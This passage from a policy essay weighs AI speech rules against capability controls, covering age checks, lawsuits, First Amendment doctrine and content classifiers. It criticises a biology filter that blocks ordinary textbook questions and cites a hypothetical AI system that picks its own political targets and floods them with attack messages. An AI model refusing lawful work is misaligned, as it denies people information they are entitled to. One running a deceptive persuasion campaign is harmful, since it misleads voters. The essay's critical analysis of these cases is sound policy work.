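This evidence concerns whether safeguards work, not how often chatbots harm children or whether age limits reduce that harm. By March 2026, at least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, says the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. Records confirming this would be strong evidence of a dangerous failure in one case, but many troubled teenagers use chatbots without harm, and some may get help from them. A comparison of similar teenagers with and without access would be more informative, but nobody has published a large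 one.

### The privacy objection

Under California's new law, an adult who refuses an age check may have to use a chatbot version meant for a 13-year-old. This matters less to someone who wants recipes than to someone with an embarrassing question about sex, who may have turned to a chatbot to avoid showing their face to anyone.

Age checks also create records that can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. New York's requirements to delete the data and offer an alternative to official documents remove much of this risk, but a company must still hold the data while it checks a user's age, and a selfie sent instead of a document is also sensitive.

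Estimating age from behaviour spares most people from showing a document, but the company has to analyse how they use the service, and they may not know which behaviour led to the estimate. The estimate will be least reliable for adults whose habits resemble a teenager's.

Some critics oppose the approach itself. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposes a federal bill that would take a parenting decision away from parents. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that age verification and blanket bans already failed on social media. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

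Parental controls do little for a child whose parents never set them up. Better crisis responses for all users would help those children and adults in distress, without anyone having to give their age. Companies could improve these responses first and keep age checks for the few things that are acceptable only for adults, such as erotica.

### How far speech rules have expanded

The six-part measure gives a mixed result for 2020 to 2026.

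| Part | Change | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People excluded | Expanded | Minors lost open-ended chat on Character.AI; three countries briefly blocked Grok |
| Topics covered | Mixed | Fewer written bans on offensive content for adults at OpenAI; more for minors; required political limits in China |
| Models covered | Expanded | One company's rules came first, then laws covering whole classes of chatbot |
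| Data demanded of users | Expanded most | OpenAI began estimating ages and asking some adults for selfies; California and New York made age checks a legal matter |
| Who decides | Mixed | Legislators now make some decisions in public; OpenAI makes others case by case, such as those on national security |
| Whether users are told | Improved in the US | Latitude tested its 2021 filter without notice; ChatGPT users can check whether they are in the under-18 version |

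Loosening the rules on content can also require users to give up more personal data. OpenAI was willing to allow more sexual content only if it could first establish which users were adults. Similarly, security workers showed identity documents to get fewer refusals. Neither arrangement helps adults who want to stay anonymous.

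## Can speech rules and capability controls be kept apart?

OpenAI enforces a speech rule when it asks some adults for a selfie so that ChatGPT will stop treating them as teenagers. It enforces a capability control when it asks some security workers for identity documents so that its models will help them more with hacking. It is usually easy to tell apart the reasons for these two kinds of restriction, but not the tools that enforce them. The two are hardest to separate in limits on persuasion and in capability controls that block a whole subject.

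### Six points of comparison

| Point | Capability control | Speech rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How harm comes about | Someone acts on the output, or a computer runs it | People see or believe the output, or it depicts someone without consent |
| Whether uplift can be measured | Yes in principle, by comparing people with and without the model | Rarely, and the result often wouldn't matter |
| Whether vetting a user removes the objection | Often | Rarely, except for age |
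| Whether the reason lapses once others have the ability | Mostly | No |
| What an error costs | A missed request may help an attacker; a wrong block delays useful work | A missed request may hurt or mislead people; a wrong block suppresses a joke or an argument |
| Who is competent to judge | Specialists who can test the output | No particular profession; courts, if the material may be unlawful |

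Outsiders can check the points about vetting and availability most easily. A company that gives attack code to a verified hospital but not to a stranger is worried about what the stranger might do, while a company that refuses to write a racist joke for anyone objects to the joke itself. By September 2026 Anthropic let any customer use its models to look for flaws in source code, which weaker models could already do, but no company would start writing slurs because a rival's model does.

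Age is an exception, because the objection to giving a 13-year-old erotica doesn't apply to an adult. Speech rules and capability controls also differ in whether expertise qualifies someone to judge. A virologist can say whether a laboratory protocol would work, but no degree qualifies anyone to decide whether a joke about a president is too cruel.

### Six requests

| Request | How harm comes about | Is uplift measurable? | Does vetting help? | Does the reason lapse? | Costlier error | Who can judge? |
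| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political satire | Readers take offence or believe it | Not usefully | No | No | Blocking it | Readers |
| A slur | It insults or frightens someone | Not usefully | Sometimes | No | Depends on context | People who know the context |
| Sexual deepfake of a real person | The image violates the person shown | Yes, as skill and time saved | No, only that person's consent does | No | Allowing it | The person shown, and courts |
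| Working attack code | Someone runs it | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Depends on the target | Security specialists |
| Pathogen protocol | Someone follows it | Yes, but slowly and at high cost | Partly | Partly | Allowing it | Biologists and biosecurity specialists |
| Mass-produced persuasion | It changes or deceives many minds | Yes | Hardly | Partly | Disputed | Nobody by general agreement |

Satire clearly belongs under speech rules, and attack code under capability controls. A pathogen protocol almost as clearly belongs under capability controls, although vetting users is less reassuring in this case because a single trusted insider could kill many people. The availability of a similar protocol elsewhere is also a weaker reason to provide one when a mistake could start an epidemic.

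Requests for slurs still fall under speech rules, even though some people have good reasons to make them. A moderator may need a list of slurs to build a filter, and a novelist may need a slur for a character. Knowing the purpose helps in deciding whether to answer, but no one has to measure whether the model is a better source of slurs than a dictionary.

Deepfakes don't fit well under either speech rules or capability controls. Image generators do make them easier to produce, but verifying the user's identity doesn't make a deepfake acceptable, and neither does the existence of many other apps that can make it. Deepfakes mostly belong with speech rules, though they are much easier to restrict than satire because they have an identifiable victim who can say whether they consented.

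Persuasion is the hardest of the six. Researchers can measure it by asking people's opinions before and after they talk to a model, but a large effect doesn't show that anything wrong has happened, because a good argument for vaccination is also persuasive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical inventor who tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system picks its own targets and posts thousands of attack messages, and a state responds by banning autonomous electioneering.

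The parts of that campaign can be considered separately. A limit on how many accounts one person may automate would apply regardless of the messages' content, so it resembles a capability control. A ban on posing as real voters is close to ordinary fraud law. Without the fake accounts, the campaign is a large number of political arguments, some of them probably true. A company or government that restricts those arguments is restricting speech, however well it has measured their effect.

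### Is AI output speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how governments may regulate speech, so it does not stop a private company like Anthropic from refusing to write satire or answer questions about yeast. The legal dispute therefore matters when a government requires a restriction, or when someone sues a company over what its model wrote.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, give three arguments that the First Amendment probably protects AI output. One is that a company chooses its model's training data and rewards some answers over others, much as a publisher sets up a newspaper to produce reliable reports. They admit that this argument may cover too much, since many business decisions affect what a company publishes. Another argument is that people use models to draft their own writing, and courts already protect tools for making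 speech, such as the phone a bystander uses to film the police.

They put most weight on the right to listen. Aristotle has no constitutional rights, but a government still could not ban Americans from reading him. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected people's right to receive propaganda from foreign governments, whatever rights the senders had. By the same reasoning, a state could not forbid chatbots from discussing abortion or criticising the governor.

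Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, replies that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model answers. The model's maker designed it to say almost anything, including things the maker has never thought about or would reject. Salib argues that the maker therefore does not speak through the model, just as a parent does not speak through a child. He argues that the user is not speaking through it either, because the user wanted something they had not already thought of, and a person who asks a question does not speak through whoever answers it.

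The disagreement is narrower than the title of Salib's article suggests, because Salib accepts that Americans have a protected interest in hearing AI output. He thinks, however, that restrictions face a much weaker test when the speaker has no rights. In the main precedent, from 1972, the government refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited, and the Supreme Court required only a legitimate reason. But that case concerned who may enter the country, where courts give the government unusual freedom. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home seems more like the person waiting for foreign propaganda in the post.

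Lawfare describes another argument for leaving AI output unprotected, which is that words are speech only if the speaker knows what they are saying as they say it. Navaroli (2026) notes in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* that this test would also exclude the output of spam filters. On the other side, Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that even if chatbots are infuriating, the alternative to protecting their output is a government that decides which answers they may give.

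The best-known ruling left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot character, died by suicide. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the case. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. But she let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive that output, the right Volokh and colleagues consider most important.

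Conway allowed product-liability claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, but not about the ideas it expressed. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this division nonsensical because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. The objection is strong when the defect is the chatbot's words, as when it stays in character as a lover while a child talks about suicide. It is weaker for a missing reporting button, which a court can assess without reading any conversation.

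The free-speech group FIRE urged an early appeal, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that first rulings on a new medium can become the default for decades. The parties settled instead, so no higher court reviewed the order.

Later cases have mostly avoided deciding whether AI output is speech. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A court can allow such a claim without denying that the output is speech, because defamation law already applies to what people write. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) had predicted this combination of broad protection and the usual exceptions. A German court went further in June 2026, holding Google liable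 for false text in its AI search summaries. The court described the text as the result of an algorithm and not anyone's conviction, Navaroli reports.

### Content and function

Even if AI output counts as speech, some restrictions are much easier to defend than others. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. A law against AI criticism of the president would discriminate by viewpoint, and courts almost always strike such laws down. A law against AI discussion of elections would restrict a subject without taking a side, and would usually need a compelling reason and the least restrictive means. A cap on automated posts, regardless of content, would face the more lenient test the court applied to DVD-unlocking software in *Corley*.

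A rule against attack code seems to fall under *Corley*, but officials have to read an output to know whether it is attack code. Salib answers this problem with *Renton*, a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could operate. The city had to look at what the cinemas showed, but its stated aim was to prevent crime, not to suppress the films. Salib argues that a rule against help with bioweapons is similar, because it aims to prevent deaths and would leave people free to argue that bioterrorism is good.

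*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a later case, makes this less certain. The Supreme Court considered a ban on "material support" for terrorist groups, which covered even training in how to petition the United Nations. The government argued that the law regulated conduct, but the Court applied a stricter test than the one in *Corley* because the trainers would break the law by communicating particular advice. It still upheld the ban. A court might likewise apply the stricter test to a narrow ban on weapons instructions and uphold the ban.

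Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools shows that one law can restrict both content and function. It took effect on 1 August 2026 and applies to developers and website operators, not to people who share pictures. But it bans only tools that produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person with an intimate body part that the original photo did not show. xAI sued to block the ban, arguing that it restricts speech.

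According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a district judge refused in September to block Minnesota's nudification law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. So neither court has said whether such a law restricts speech or a tool. Mike Masnick of Techdirt condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad. It might, for instance, cover a realistic nude satire of a politician.

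Courts have been fairly receptive to rules about how a service works. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites, reasoning that the law burdened adults only incidentally. That ruling undercut Goldman's argument, from a few weeks earlier, that the First Amendment rules out mandatory age checks online. It does not settle whether states can require age checks for general chatbots, since most of what people ask them has nothing to do with sex. In August 2026 a court in San Jose refused to block a California law on addictive social media feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks that decision at length.

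Licensing raises a separate problem because it stops publication in advance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which favours restricting dangerous models, argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It predicts that courts would accept a licence for releasing models if the procedure had enough safeguards. A rule that classified AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. If officials made the secret August framework compulsory, it would probably fail even the easier test for licences, since developers could not see the criteria or appeal decisions.

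### Instructions for crime

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Salib points out that AI safety rules would rarely meet this standard. A model's instructions for growing a virus aren't advocacy, and any attack that used them might be a year away.

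*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) suggests that *Brandenburg* is often the wrong test for instructions. Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 a hired killer followed many of its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland, and the victims' relatives sued. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case go ahead, holding that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of crime but that detailed instructions can amount to helping someone commit one.

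To get an early ruling, Paladin had made the unusual concession, for the purposes of argument, that it intended the book to help murderers. The court said that a publisher who merely foresees misuse is in a different position. The case settled before trial. A federal law from 1999 also depends on the teacher's state of mind. Under it, teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction is a crime if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime, or knows that the student intends to use it for one.

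An AI company that trains its model to refuse such requests doesn't intend to help. It is harder to say how much the company must know about a particular user to be liable. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling could show how *Rice* applies when software wrote the instructions and no employee read them.

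### When a weapons filter blocks a textbook

Whether giving criminal instructions is illegal depends on intent and knowledge, but a classifier has only the text of a conversation. Companies therefore often block by subject, and a subject includes far more lawful information than dangerous instructions. Fable 5's biology block in June 2026 diverted most questions in the field, including textbook ones.

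The best argument that the line between capability controls and speech rules fails in practice is that people cannot judge some government policies without technical facts. A journalist investigating whether an epidemic could have started in a laboratory needs to understand how researchers alter viruses, and a filter built to stop bioweapons may block her questions. The company doesn't object to her article, but she gets the same refusal she would get from a company that did. Howard Morland's hydrogen-bomb article raised the same difficulty in 1979.

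Even Salib would not let a government restrict outputs as broadly as Anthropic did. Salib writes that, to avoid burdening speech too much, regulators should forbid only material help in making especially dangerous compounds, not outputs about chemistry in general. Anthropic could use a wider filter because it is a private company.

That freedom becomes a problem when officials influence the filter. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But a month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it turned away social media users who could not show that government pressure had caused the specific restrictions they complained about. Anthropic trained a stricter hacking classifier to get the export controls of June 2026 lifted. A programmer whose harmless request the classifier now blocks would struggle to prove that the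 government was responsible, or that the blocked answer counted as speech.

Defenders of capability controls can answer that companies have ways to limit how much the controls block beyond dangerous material. When Fable blocks a question, an older model answers it, so the journalist still gets most of what she needs. This would make no sense for a speech rule, since if Anthropic objected to a slur, it would not pass the request to Opus to write instead. Companies can also narrow their classifiers, as Anthropic did in August and September, and trusted access gives the full model to people with a professional need.

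The reply works well for questions that a weaker model can answer, but badly for research biologists, because the stronger model matters for their questions. Trusted access also requires people to identify themselves and explain their purpose before they can read lawful information. In the 1965 propaganda case, *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the post office held back foreign communist literature until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because people would be afraid to ask. A company may set such a condition, but a government that required one for ordinary biology would have to explain why *Lamont* did not apply.

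A narrower filter would make that explanation easier. It could require virologists to register before getting a protocol for a dangerous pathogen, much as they have to register before storing the pathogen itself, without requiring students to register to learn how vaccines work.

### Have tools moved from one purpose to the other?

Critics of capability controls fear that a company or government will later use the same tools against opinions. Some of these tools have served both purposes from the start. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta published in 2024, checks for hate speech, false information about how elections work, and help with biological weapons. A developer who installs it to block weapons questions also has a filter for the other two.

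OpenAI's moderation service expanded from policing speech towards restricting capability. In 2022 it flagged hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In September 2024 OpenAI added categories for advice on committing crimes. In October 2025 the company published gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies whatever written policy a developer gives it. A developer can switch between detecting bomb-making advice and detecting blasphemy by writing a page of new text, without retraining the model.

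Other tools expanded to protect commercial interests. Anthropic introduced its classifiers, and OpenAI its identity check for developers, to prevent misuse, and both companies later also used them to guard against copying by rivals.

Identity data collected for one purpose can also be used for another without a new check. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle US government claims that it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had given to secure their accounts. OpenAI uses the same contractor, Persona, for age checks and for verifying developers. Sharing a contractor would make it easier for OpenAI to use either set of records for the other purpose, though it does not show that OpenAI has done so.

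Courts can put stored conversations to new uses, whatever the company has promised. In 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had asked it to delete, and later to hand over 20 million conversations as evidence, with identifying details removed. Anthropic keeps records of Fable conversations for 30 days to catch attackers, but they could also be useful to a prosecutor or a divorce lawyer.

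No company in these cases used a weapons classifier to restrict a political opinion. The moves towards commercial use are better documented, and companies have an obvious reason to make them. A move towards restricting opinions would be harder to notice, because companies seldom publish the full instructions for their classifiers. Researchers could look for one by asking a model the same political and scientific questions before and after each update. That would reveal new refusals, but it could easily miss a hidden restriction like Fable 5's original one on AI development.
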